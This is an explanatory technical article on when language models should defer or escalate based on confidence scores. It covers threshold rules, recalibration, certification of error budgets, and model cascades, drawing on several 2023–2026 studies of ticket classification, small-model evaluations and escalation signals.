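*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns against applying Chow's rule to scores that are only estimates. One alternative is to try several thresholds on marked replies and keep the one with the lowest cost. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) compared both approaches on a system that either sends an IT help desk request to one of eight queues or passes it to a person. Sending a request to the wrong queue cost 5 and passing it to a person cost 1, so Chow's rule gave a threshold of 0.80.

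For a simple classifier based on word frequencies, a threshold of 0.60 gave the lowest average cost on the calibration data, 0.461 per ticket. Raising the threshold to 0.80 increased the cost to 0.537. The classifier must therefore have been right on more than 80% of the tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.80, so it was underconfident about them. On new tickets, the threshold of 0.60 gave a cost of 0.472, compared with 0.763 for sending every ticket to a queue automatically.

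The language models in the same study were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.332 to 0.594. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples in the prompt, gave a confidence of 100% for all 1,000 test tickets and got 45.9% of them right. A system that used this score would defer no tickets, at an average cost of about 2.7 per ticket, compared with 1 for deferring them all. After isotonic regression, every ticket had a score of 0.48, so the system would defer them all. Seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt deferred every ticket after this correction, and the eighth deferred all but 19.

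Gupta chose the costs for illustration, and the comparison is weak evidence of which kind of model is better, because the word-frequency classifier was trained on 33,486 labeled tickets, while the language models saw at most 24 examples and no definitions of the queues. But the GPT-4o-mini result shows how recalibration can prevent a large loss without making the scores better at finding errors, since the AUROC was 0.5 both before and after.

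A deferral system could also tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer and let it decide when to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested this by putting the penalty in the prompt, and found that models kept answering even when it was far larger than the reward for a right answer. A program that compares the confidence score with a threshold avoids this problem.

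### Choosing a threshold from an error budget

Some organisations would rather limit the error rate than put a price on errors. The desk then uses the lowest threshold that keeps the selective risk within the limit, since this gives the highest coverage. If no threshold meets the limit, it defers everything. In the table above, the desk can send half its replies under a 20% limit and none under a 10% limit.

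A 10% error budget and a 90% threshold from Chow's rule are different requirements. The budget applies to the average over all replies the desk sends, so very reliable replies can offset doubtful ones. Suppose the scores are calibrated, and half the replies have a score of 0.98 and half 0.84. Sending them all gives an error rate of 9%, which is within the budget. But if an error is ten times as bad as a deferral, the desk should defer the second half, because sending one of those replies is, on average, 1.6 times as bad as deferring it.

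If scores are calibrated, at least 90% of the answers above a threshold of 0.9 are right. Shen puts the figure at about 90%, but it is 95% if the scores above the threshold are spread evenly from 0.9 to 1. A desk that wants an average error rate of 10% can therefore often use a threshold lower than 0.9.

### Why recalibration doesn't change the curve

Shen proves that a strictly increasing recalibration leaves the risk-coverage curve and the AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling of a single score and Platt scaling with a positive slope are both recalibrations of this kind.

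For the proof, let m be a strictly increasing function that maps raw scores to new ones. For any threshold t on the new scores, let r be the lowest raw score that m maps to t or more. A reply then has a new score of at least t exactly when its raw score is at least r. The two thresholds send the same replies, so they give the same coverage and selective risk. Conversely, any raw threshold r sends the same replies as the new threshold m(r). The raw and new scores therefore have the same risk-coverage curve. The AUROC also stays the same, because it depends only on how the scores rank the answers, and m preserves that ranking, including ties.

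Recalibration would replace the desk's scores in the five bins with 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and leave the table's coverage and risk columns unchanged. With the raw scores, a threshold of 0.9 sends 500 replies, of which 100 are wrong, and defers the other 500, so the total cost is 100 × 10 + 500 × 1 = 1,500. With the recalibrated scores, the same threshold defers all 1,000 replies, which moves the desk to a better point on the same curve, with a total cost of 1,000.

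The desk could have found that point by testing thresholds on the marked replies it used for recalibration. With calibrated scores, the desk doesn't have to repeat this search when its costs change. If the cost of an error falls from 10 to 4, it can use Chow's rule to calculate the new threshold, 0.75, and send the replies with a score of 0.80.

Several experiments fit the proof:

- *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models that moderate online content. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 and left the curves unchanged. The models' usefulness for deferral varied widely. When each model decided only the half of the cases it was most confident about, the error rate was 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B but 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B.
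- *Pinocchio* (2026) trains a separate program to estimate confidence from a model's text. On subjects missing from its training data, Platt scaling with about 100 marked answers lowered the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050, but it couldn't restore the AUROC that the program had lost on those subjects.
- Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers and found that temperature scaling improved the ECE but barely moved the curve. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks moved it most.

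A study that reports only the curve would miss the benefit of recalibration. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which tests recalibrated graders on new subjects, therefore also measures the loss from decisions made at a threshold fixed in advance.

The proof doesn't cover isotonic regression, which can give different raw scores the same new score. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the number of distinct scores from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes to one. A desk then has fewer thresholds to choose from, so it may have to defer many more replies than necessary to meet its budget. The desk can avoid this by using the raw scores to break ties.

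To improve the curve, a system needs information that the original score doesn't contain. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* compared the average token probability of an answer with a self-check score, obtained by asking the model to check that answer. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B could answer 0.9% of questions at a 10% error rate using the average token probability, and 46.3% using the self-check. On TruthfulQA, the gain was much smaller, and the total log-probability of the answer did better than the self-check.

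### What knowing the group adds

The type of question can also help predict whether a reply is right. The 500 password replies and 500 overdraft replies discussed earlier all have a score of 0.80, but 95% of the password replies are right, compared with 65% of the overdraft replies. The percentages come from an example by Manggala and colleagues.

With a single shared score, any threshold sends either all 1,000 replies or none. Sending them all gives an error rate of 20%, so with an error budget of 10% the desk can send none. Recalibrating the shared score can't help, because it is already calibrated. If the desk instead gives password replies a score of 0.95 and overdraft replies a score of 0.65, a threshold of 0.9 sends only the password replies, which raises coverage from zero to 50% with an error rate of 5%.

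| Scores | Replies sent | Wrong replies sent | Selective risk | Cost, if an error costs 10 and a deferral 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 for all, threshold 0.9 | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 |
| 0.80 for all, threshold 0.8 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 0.95 and 0.65, threshold 0.9 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 750 |

This correction can change the curve because it depends on more than the raw score. It gives two replies with the same raw score different corrected scores, and in other cases a correction by group can reverse the order of two replies. Within the budget, the desk could even send 100 randomly chosen overdraft replies, since 25 + 35 = 60 errors among 600 replies is 10%. At these costs, however, sending each one would cost 3.5, while deferring it would cost only 1.

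A group correction doesn't always affect decisions. If password replies were right 85% of the time and overdraft replies 75%, separate scores would be more accurate than a shared 0.80, but the desk would still defer both groups at a threshold of 0.9. The correction can also do harm if it relies on too few marked replies. If the desk marks 20 overdraft replies and 18 happen to be right, their corrected score will be 0.9, and the desk will start sending replies that are wrong a third of the time.

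Rabanser and Papernot describe a test for whether such information is available. The desk trains a second program to predict which replies are wrong, using both the questions and the confidence scores. If this program predicts errors better than the scores alone do, the ranking can still be improved. Rabanser and Papernot link this test to multicalibration, citing a proof that scores are multicalibrated over a rich enough set of groups when no such program can predict errors better than the scores do.

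Most of the evidence on group corrections in language models concerns calibration and the Brier score, so it doesn't directly show how much coverage a desk would gain. Manggala and colleagues did test their method on selective answering, but their measure can improve even if the order of the replies doesn't change.

### Shen's test of eleven small models

Shen tested whether a small model's stated confidence is good enough for deciding when it should defer. The test used eleven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Organisations often run models of this size on their own computers to keep data private, so they can't assume that the model is strong enough to answer alone.

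Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, giving a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. In each set, 200 questions were used to fit the corrections and choose thresholds, and the remaining 1,271 ARC questions and 617 TruthfulQA questions were used for testing. The models made 25,168 predictions in total.

The table shows nine of the 22 combinations of model and question set. The last column gives test coverage at thresholds that passed a statistical check for a 20% error budget, explained below.

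| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 | None |
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 | None |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.538 | None |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 | None |
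| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 | None |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.640 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.579 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 | 43.6% |

Larger models had a lower ECE because their accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, which hardly changed. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in all 22 combinations, whatever the model's size.

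The scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66 across the 22 combinations. Calibration can do little about this. For Llama3.1-8B on ARC, for example, Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.027 but left the AUROC at 0.538.

### Where temperature scaling fails

Temperature scaling failed badly on the weakest models, and Shen shows why. No temperature can bring a score from above 0.5 to below it, because positive log-odds stay positive. If all the scores are above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, the average score must exceed the accuracy. The ECE is at least as large as that difference, so

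ECE > 0.5 − accuracy.

Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so no temperature could bring its expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.276. The best temperature gave 0.283. Platt scaling, which can also shift the scores, reached 0.060.

In eight combinations, the search for the best temperature ended at its upper limit of 100. Shen reports that the ECE in all eight was within one percentage point of the theoretical minimum. The accuracies and ECEs in the paper support this for only five, and the other three were 1.5, 1.7 and 3.0 points above the minimum. The temperature limit may explain part of the difference, because even at 100, a score of 99.9% becomes 51.7% rather than 50%.

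The paper also overstates the advantage of Platt scaling by calling it better than temperature scaling throughout. Platt scaling had the lower ECE in 15 combinations, temperature scaling in six, and they tied in one. For Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, both methods slightly increased the ECE. Platt scaling is clearly the safer choice for very overconfident models, but the difference between the two is often small when a model gets most questions right.

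### A certificate from 200 questions

A system with an 18% error rate on a few marked answers may still exceed a 20% limit in use. Shen therefore accepts a threshold only if an upper bound on its true error rate is within the allowed limit. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an earlier method for choosing thresholds with such a guarantee.

The limit is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose n of the 200 marked answers score above a threshold and k of those n are wrong. The bound is the error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is δ, which Shen sets to 0.05. At any higher error rate, so few errors would be even less likely. For example, if all 200 answers score above the threshold and 20 are wrong, the observed error rate is 10% and the bound is about 14%.

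Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The method corrects for this by dividing δ by the number of candidate thresholds, so with 20 candidates, δ becomes 0.0025. A threshold that all 200 answers exceed then passes a 20% budget with at most 24 errors and a 10% budget with at most 8.

With a 20% budget, only three of the 22 combinations passed:

- Qwen2.5-14B on ARC answered 99.8% of the test questions, with 8.1% errors.
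- Qwen2.5-7B on ARC answered 93.3%, with 10.8% errors.
- Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA answered 43.6%, with 14.2% errors.

In the first two, the models were accurate enough to meet the budget by answering everything, so the confidence scores contributed little. Deferral made the difference only in the third, where Qwen2.5-14B would have got 21.5% of the TruthfulQA questions wrong if it had answered them all. It had to defer more than half of them to reduce this to 14.2%.

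With a 10% error budget, none passed, even though Qwen2.5-14B met the budget on the ARC test questions with an error rate of 8.1%. At that rate, 200 calibration questions would contain about 16 errors, twice as many as the check allows. Certifying an error rate so close to the limit would take roughly 2,000 marked questions.

Gemma3-12B similarly failed the check, although it got only 10.8% of the ARC test questions wrong and could have answered them all while staying well within a 20% budget. At that error rate, 200 questions contain about 22 errors on average, so an unlucky sample or a few more candidate thresholds would be enough to make it fail. Some refusals reveal a missing capability, which is how Shen presents them, but others only show that 200 questions are too few. A desk that gets a refusal should look at the observed error rate before giving up on the model.

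### Thresholds that fail on a new task

The certificate holds only for questions from the same source as the marked ones. Shen also took thresholds chosen on ARC for a 20% budget and used them on TruthfulQA, first with the raw scores and then after fitting a separate temperature to each set of questions.

| Model | Coverage, raw | Errors, raw | Coverage, temperature | Errors, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
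| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | – |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

All five models exceeded the budget with the raw scores. The models' stated confidence was high on both sets, so thresholds that were adequate for the easier questions let through nearly all the harder ones, except in Gemma3-4B. The separate temperatures helped Gemma3-12B a great deal, because its scores on TruthfulQA contained some information about errors (AUROC 0.640) and the temperature moved the threshold to a better point on the curve. They did not help Llama3.1-8B, whose AUROC was 0.519.

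Fitting a temperature to a new task requires answers from that task that have been marked right or wrong, and the same answers can be used to choose a new threshold directly. A temperature fitted to the task but shared across models would not be enough. In the 14 combinations of model and task where temperature scaling could work, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for all of them, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one per combination.

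### How far Shen's results reach

The proof that recalibration preserves the curve holds for any model and any score, but the measurements come from a single author and cover only models released in 2024 and 2025 with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Shen ran the models on a laptop in quantised form, with weights stored in fewer bits to save memory, and didn't test whether quantisation affected their stated confidence. Every question was multiple choice, so the AUROCs may not apply to a support desk's free-text replies.

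The study also tests only stated confidence. The self-checking results in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* suggest that small models can provide more useful scores, at least on some kinds of question, but that paper's set-up differs too much from Shen's to compare the numbers directly.

Shen repeated the TruthfulQA test on three models with a reworded prompt. Accuracy changed by at most four percentage points and the overconfidence remained. But the reported AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.58, so Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 0.629 to 0.58 or less. Qwen2.5-14B's TruthfulQA certificate was the only one that depended on good ranking, so a desk would need to repeat the check after any change to the prompt.

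One strength of the study is that Shen shuffled the answer options in TruthfulQA before testing the models, because the correct option was always listed first. Otherwise, a model that favoured the first letter would have looked accurate, and its high confidence would have looked justified. The flaw affects any study that used the same version, scored the letters and kept the original order.

### One threshold for several groups

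A single threshold can produce very different results across groups, even on a familiar task. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared translations of the same questions in 51 languages and found that one fixed threshold gave unequal coverage across them. It also describes a concurrent study of a text classifier that returned a set of possible labels, with a threshold meant to make the set contain the right label 90% of the time. The classifier met this target on average but reached only 77.5% for Somali. Separate thresholds for each language, fitted with 100 to 200 labeled examples, restored the target rate.

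*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds by group with the same Clopper-Pearson bound that Shen uses. The groups form a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower groups, such as hard questions on one subject, below. The system first tries the threshold of the narrowest group a question belongs to. If the question fails that threshold, or the group had too little data to certify one, the system tries the next broader group. Each broader group's threshold is set using only the marked questions that the narrower groups didn't answer, because these tend to be harder than the rest.

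When the mix of questions changed moderately, a system with a single threshold exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials. Salem and colleagues used a separate threshold for each group of questions and saw no violations on ARC for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B in 500 trials. When questions were no longer grouped by difficulty, the violation rate rose to 11%, so the result depended on the choice of groups. On MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions, Qwen3-4B deferred every question.

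The group thresholds reduced coverage on ARC by 22 to 37 percentage points, whereas knowing the group raised coverage in the password example. The desk in that example had one budget for all its replies, so it could send the reliable group and defer the other. Salem and colleagues instead require every group to stay within the budget, so correct answers to easy questions can no longer offset errors on hard ones. Each group also has fewer marked answers, which widens its bound. With a 10% budget and δ at 0.05, a single group needs at least 29 marked answers above the threshold even if none of them is wrong. If the desk wants the guarantee to hold for all five groups together, δ falls to 0.01 for each group, and each needs at least 44.

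## When is the small model's confidence enough to decide whether to call a larger one?

The small model's confidence is enough when the questions it is least sure of are also the ones on which the larger model improves most over it. A low confidence score shows that the small model is probably wrong, but calling the larger model is worthwhile only if that model is more likely to be right. It may not be, because the larger model makes mistakes too, often on the same questions as the small one.

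### The best rule for two models

Suppose the small model has a probability q₁ of answering a question correctly and the larger model has a probability q₂. Count a wrong answer as a loss of 1, and let c be the price of calling the larger model in the same units. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − q₁, and escalating has one of 1 − q₂ + c. The system should escalate if

1 − q₂ + c < 1 − q₁, or q₂ − q₁ > c.

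*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other rule has a lower expected loss. The desk can use this rule without putting a price on calls. If it instead limits the share of questions it escalates, there is a price at which the rule makes the best use of that limit.

Here are two questions, with a price of 0.10:

| Question | Small model right | Larger model right | Gain from escalating | Best decision | Decision with a threshold of 0.5 |
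|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | Keep | Escalate |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 | Escalate | Keep |

The threshold leads to the wrong decision for both A and B, even though their scores of 0.40 and 0.60 are the small model's true chances of being right. It calls the larger model for A but not for B, for a total expected loss of 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05. The best rule does the opposite and has an expected loss of 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. Each wrong decision adds the difference between the gain from calling the larger model and the price of the call, which is 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B.

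Moving the threshold helps only partly. A threshold above 0.60 escalates both questions, with a loss of 0.80, and one below 0.40 escalates neither, with a loss of 1.00. No threshold escalates B without A. Recalibration can't change this, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The system needs information about the larger model, which the small model's confidence doesn't contain.

### When a threshold makes the best decisions

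If the larger model is equally likely to be right on every question, q₂ is a constant and the rule becomes q₁ < q₂ − c. For example, if the larger model is always 95% likely to be right and the price c is 0.10, the system should escalate every question on which the small model is less than 85% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule, with the larger model in place of staff who have a fixed error rate.

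Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold is also optimal when q₂ varies if sorting the questions by q₁ gives the same order as sorting them by q₁ − q₂. Suppose the larger model raises the chance of a right answer from 0.95 to 0.98 on easy questions and from 0.60 to 0.90 on moderately hard ones. A threshold works here because the larger model helps more on the questions where the small model is less confident. If the desk also receives very hard questions, where the chance rises only from 0.15 to 0.20, the two orders no longer match. The small model is least confident on these questions, but the larger model is hardly better at them.

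A team can check whether the small model's confidence is enough by running both models on questions with known answers and comparing their accuracy at each confidence level. If the larger model's advantage shrinks steadily as the small model's confidence rises, a threshold on that confidence is enough, whether or not the scores are calibrated.

### Where the larger model's advantage doesn't follow confidence

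Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three settings in which a threshold can do badly, and they tested each one with image classifiers.

A threshold on the small model's confidence can work poorly when the larger model is a specialist. In one experiment, the small model had trained on all the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, while the larger one had trained on every dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the others. The threshold sent the larger model any picture the small one was unsure about, including many that the larger one was bad at. Comparing the two models' confidence did much better, because it selected mainly dogs. A real cascade can't make this comparison, since it would have to call the larger model on every picture, but the result shows how much a threshold loses. When the larger model had trained on all the pictures, the comparison did little better than the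 threshold.

Noisy labels cause a different problem by making the small model defer when the larger one can't help. The researchers randomly labeled the training pictures in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in another image dataset, CIFAR-100. Neither model could learn these classes, so the small model was unsure of them and the larger one did no better. Deferring based on a confidence threshold still sent these pictures to the larger model. A support desk would have the same problem with questions that its own documents answer inconsistently.

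In the third setting, the mix of classes differed between training and testing. In training, 50 or 75 of the 100 classes had only 50 pictures each instead of 500, but all classes were equally common in the test. The larger model did better on the rare classes, and the small model's confidence poorly predicted where the larger model would do better.

Instead of using a threshold, a developer can train a small program to predict the larger model's advantage. The developer first runs both models on labeled examples and gives each example a target of +1 if only the larger model was right, −1 if only the small one was right, and 0 otherwise. The average of this target over similar examples is q₂ − q₁, the left side of the best rule. The program learns to predict the target from the small model's output, so the cascade can decide without calling the larger model. One variant predicts the difference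 between the probabilities that the two models give the correct label, and another predicts the larger model's confidence.

These learned rules beat a threshold in all three settings, but brought little or no gain in the ordinary versions of the same tasks. They can also overfit. In one of the dog experiments, even a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, did well on its training examples but not on new ones. And if the small model's output doesn't help predict where the larger one fails, the best a learned rule can do is assume the larger model has a constant error rate, which makes the rule equivalent to a threshold.

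### Scores for long answers

A language model gives a probability for every token in its answer, whereas an image classifier gives one for the whole answer. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, studied how a cascade should combine the token probabilities. Multiplying them, or adding their logarithms, penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.98, a 10-token answer scores 0.82 and a 100-token answer scores 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, the cascade keeps the short answer and escalates the long one, whether or not the larger model would improve it.

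Averaging the token log-probabilities removes the penalty on long answers but can hide a very uncertain token. Suppose one token, the amount of an overdraft fee, has a probability of 0.30 and all the others have 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.78 in a 5-token answer but 0.98 in a 100-token answer, although the fee is equally uncertain in both. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues therefore also consider quantiles of the token probabilities, such as the lowest value, and rules trained on the token probabilities to decide when to call the larger model.

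### What confidence adds to random escalation

A cascade could also pick the questions to escalate at random. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much accuracy a confidence score adds to this. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two models' accuracies. If we average over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%, the gain is

π₁(1 − π₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(AUROC₂ − ½).

AUROC₁ measures how well the small model's score ranks that model's right answers above its wrong ones. AUROC₂ measures how well the same score ranks questions the larger model gets right above those it gets wrong.

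To derive the formula, let r be a question's rank by confidence, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If the system escalates the lowest share t of questions, this question goes to the larger model whenever t is above r, which happens for a share 1 − r of the possible rates. Under random escalation, its chance averages ½. The score therefore escalates it more often than chance by ½ − r. With Y₁ and Y₂ equal to 1 if the respective model is right and 0 if it is wrong, escalating changes the result by Y₂ − Y₁, so the average gain is

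E[(Y₂ − Y₁)(½ − r)] = Cov(Y₁, r) − Cov(Y₂, r).

The covariance between correctness and rank is π(1 − π) times the difference in average rank between right and wrong answers. That difference equals AUROC − ½, which gives the two terms.

Now suppose half of the desk's questions are like A and half like B, with ties broken at random. The small model is right on 50% of them and the larger one on 70%. The small model's score predicts which of its own answers are correct with an AUROC of 0.60, and which of the larger model's are correct with an AUROC of 0.80. Before rounding, the gain is 0.0250 − 0.0625 = −0.0375, so escalating by confidence gives an accuracy 3.75 percentage points lower, on average, than escalating at random. This happens even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and better than chance at finding the small model's errors, because a low score in this mix mostly marks questions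 that are hard for both models.

### Cascades built from eight language models

Bouchard tested how well confidence works for deferral with eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and five benchmarks: MMLU, TriviaQA, competition mathematics (MATH), short factual questions (SimpleQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard searched exhaustively for the models and thresholds that did best on half of the questions, then measured their accuracy on the other half. Bouchard repeated this for 50 random splits.

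Five of the study's nine scores come directly from token probabilities. They include the geometric mean, the lowest token probability and an average certainty, which is high when the model puts most of the probability on few candidates for each token. The other four scores are learned. Two predict whether the current model is right, and two, following Jitkrittum and colleagues, predict the difference between the next model's correctness and the current one's. In each pair, one score is based on the five token scores and the other on a numerical representation of the question and answer. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, of cascades of up to two models over the best single model that fitted the budget.

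| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA | MATH | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average certainty | 3.93 | 5.72 | 2.80 | 8.22 | 7.01 |
| From token scores, predicting correctness | 3.90 | 6.61 | 2.44 | 7.45 | 5.98 |
| From token scores, predicting the difference | 3.89 | 6.62 | 3.02 | 7.79 | 6.48 |
| From the text, predicting correctness | 2.33 | 5.27 | 2.13 | 6.18 | 4.65 |
| From the text, predicting the difference | 2.30 | 7.20 | 3.46 | 7.60 | 7.32 |

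The gains range from 2.1 to 8.2 points across the nine scores. In support of the theory, predicting the difference did better than predicting correctness from the same input in eight of the ten comparisons, though once by only 0.01. The score in the last row was the best on three benchmarks, but the simple average certainty was best on MMLU and SimpleQA. The best way to combine token probabilities also depends on the benchmark, since the geometric mean did better than the lowest token probability on all of them except TriviaQA.

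Part of these gains comes from using more of the budget, not from choosing the right questions to escalate. If a budget lies between the prices of two models, a single-model system has to use the cheaper one and leave the rest unspent, whereas a cascade can spend it on some calls to the more expensive one. On SimpleQA, with average certainty as the score, the cascades' extra spending over the single models averaged 60% of the budget. Escalating questions at random would also have captured part of the gain.

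Bouchard's formula separates how well confidence predicts the first model's correctness from how well it predicts the second's. On MMLU, average certainty had an AUROC of 0.80 for the first model's answers and 0.68 for the second's in the chosen pairs, and using it to decide when to escalate beat random escalation by 2.3 points. On TriviaQA, the AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.65, and the gain was 2.6 points. In both cases, the second effect cancelled much of the benefit of the first.

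Bouchard also checked how the larger model's advantage changed with the small model's confidence. In the typical pair, the advantage shrank or stayed level over 71% to 99% of the steps up the confidence scale, depending on the benchmark. Jitkrittum and colleagues' condition therefore roughly held, which helps explain why thresholds work as well as they do. But the advantage often shrank only slightly as confidence rose. Low average certainty predicted fairly well on which questions the larger model would correct a wrong answer in TriviaQA (AUROC 0.76) and MMLU (0.68), but did so poorly in LiveCodeBench (0.57), MATH (0.55) and SimpleQA (0.49).

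A fixed price per call is also a simplification, because some questions lead to longer replies. On LiveCodeBench, the cost of the larger model's reply varied noticeably with the small model's confidence. Anyone paying per token should compare the gain in accuracy with the expected cost of that call, and leave some room in the budget. The two-model cascades chosen with average certainty overspent on new questions at 26% to 50% of the budgets. The average overspend across all budgets was 1% to 5%, counting those that were not exceeded as zero.

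### Why a third model rarely helps

With more than two models, the system chooses at each stage between the current answer and the one the remaining models would return. Bouchard proves that at the best thresholds, escalating borderline questions gains the same accuracy per extra dollar at every stage. If one stage gained more, the system could improve its accuracy at the same cost by escalating more questions there and fewer elsewhere. A threshold search based on this principle came within 0.07 points of an exhaustive search on the questions used to choose the thresholds.

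Allowing more than two models in a cascade improved accuracy little, if at all. Bouchard compared cascades of up to three, four and five models with cascades of up to two, for nine scores and five benchmarks. In 118 of these 135 comparisons, the deeper cascades did not improve accuracy on new questions, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

Part of the reason is overfitting, since a search over more models and thresholds finds more combinations that do well by luck. But the possible gain was also small. Even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, using average certainty, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

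Bouchard simulated better confidence scores to find out what would make a third model useful. The simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.90 for each model's own answers, while the real scores reached 0.63 to 0.80 at the first stage of the chosen pairs. When the simulated scores depended only on whether the current model was right, adding a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks.

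Bouchard then mixed each question's difficulty into the scores, measuring it as the share of the other seven models that got the question wrong, and adjusted the scores to keep the AUROC at 0.90. In the table, "own" scores include no question difficulty, and "shared" scores include as much of it as the construction allowed. The gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | AUROC for the later answer, own | Shared | Gain over random escalation, own | Shared | Gain from a third model, own | Shared |
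|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.68 | 0.89 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.81 | −0.15 |
| TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.91 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.07 | −0.04 |
| MATH | 0.67 | 0.93 | 3.9 | −1.1 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.79 | 3.2 | −1.8 | 0.57 | −0.08 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.64 | 0.89 | 5.3 | −0.1 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

Both sets of scores identify the current model's errors equally well, but the second also predicts which questions the later models will get wrong. On MATH, SimpleQA and LiveCodeBench, escalating by these scores is no better than escalating at random, or worse. Shared difficulty also makes the later thresholds less effective, because the questions that reach the second model are already the hard ones, and a score based on difficulty does little to distinguish between them.

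The simulation shows that an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't guarantee a good cascade. Bouchard built the simulated scores from the correct answers, so a real score with the same AUROC might behave differently. The experiments with real scores leave out stated confidence, self-checks and agreement between samples because these need extra calls. Stated confidence may be more or less closely tied to shared difficulty than token probabilities are, and only a test on pairs of models could show which.

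### Mistakes in testing an escalation score

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, describe how they came to accept a good result and then withdrew it. Their score is a form of semantic entropy. The small model answers each question ten times, a second program groups the answers that mean the same, and the score is

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. It is zero if all ten agree and rises as they spread out. The authors tested it with two Gemma 3 models, of 1 and 12 billion parameters, on 250 GSM8K problems, and with small and large Gemma models on 96 artificial arithmetic problems, which they ran twice.

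On the arithmetic problems, the score detected the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867. A simple measure of difficulty, the number of digits multiplied by the number of operations in the question, did just as well without calling a model. On GSM8K, semantic entropy was far better than the difficulty measure used there, the number of calculation lines in the reference solution.

| AUROC for predicting that | GSM8K, entropy | GSM8K, difficulty | Arithmetic, entropy | Arithmetic, difficulty |
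|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small model is wrong | 0.871 | 0.649 | 0.830 and 0.867 | 0.839 and 0.830 |
| The small model is wrong and the larger one right | 0.734 | 0.522 | 0.613 and 0.666 | 0.563 and 0.559 |
| The larger model is wrong | 0.639 | 0.633 | 0.722 and 0.714 | 0.791 and 0.791 |

Without this baseline, the results on the two sets look equally good. The first two rows also show why a study has to state what its score predicts. A cascade gains accuracy only from the questions in the second row, where every figure for entropy is lower than in the first. Difficulty predicts these questions badly because they lie in the middle of the range, between the easy problems that both models solve and the hardest ones that both fail.

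Another mistake is to test an escalation rule on questions where it cannot be more accurate than always calling the larger model. Even a perfect rule gains accuracy over that baseline only on questions that the small model gets right and the larger one gets wrong. These made up 8.8% of the GSM8K problems, 2.1% of the arithmetic ones, and none of a small preliminary sample from PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. Pishehvar and colleagues recommend checking this share before a full experiment. However, the share limits only the gain in accuracy, and many cascades aim instead to match the larger model for less money, which is possible even if the larger model is never worse than the small one.

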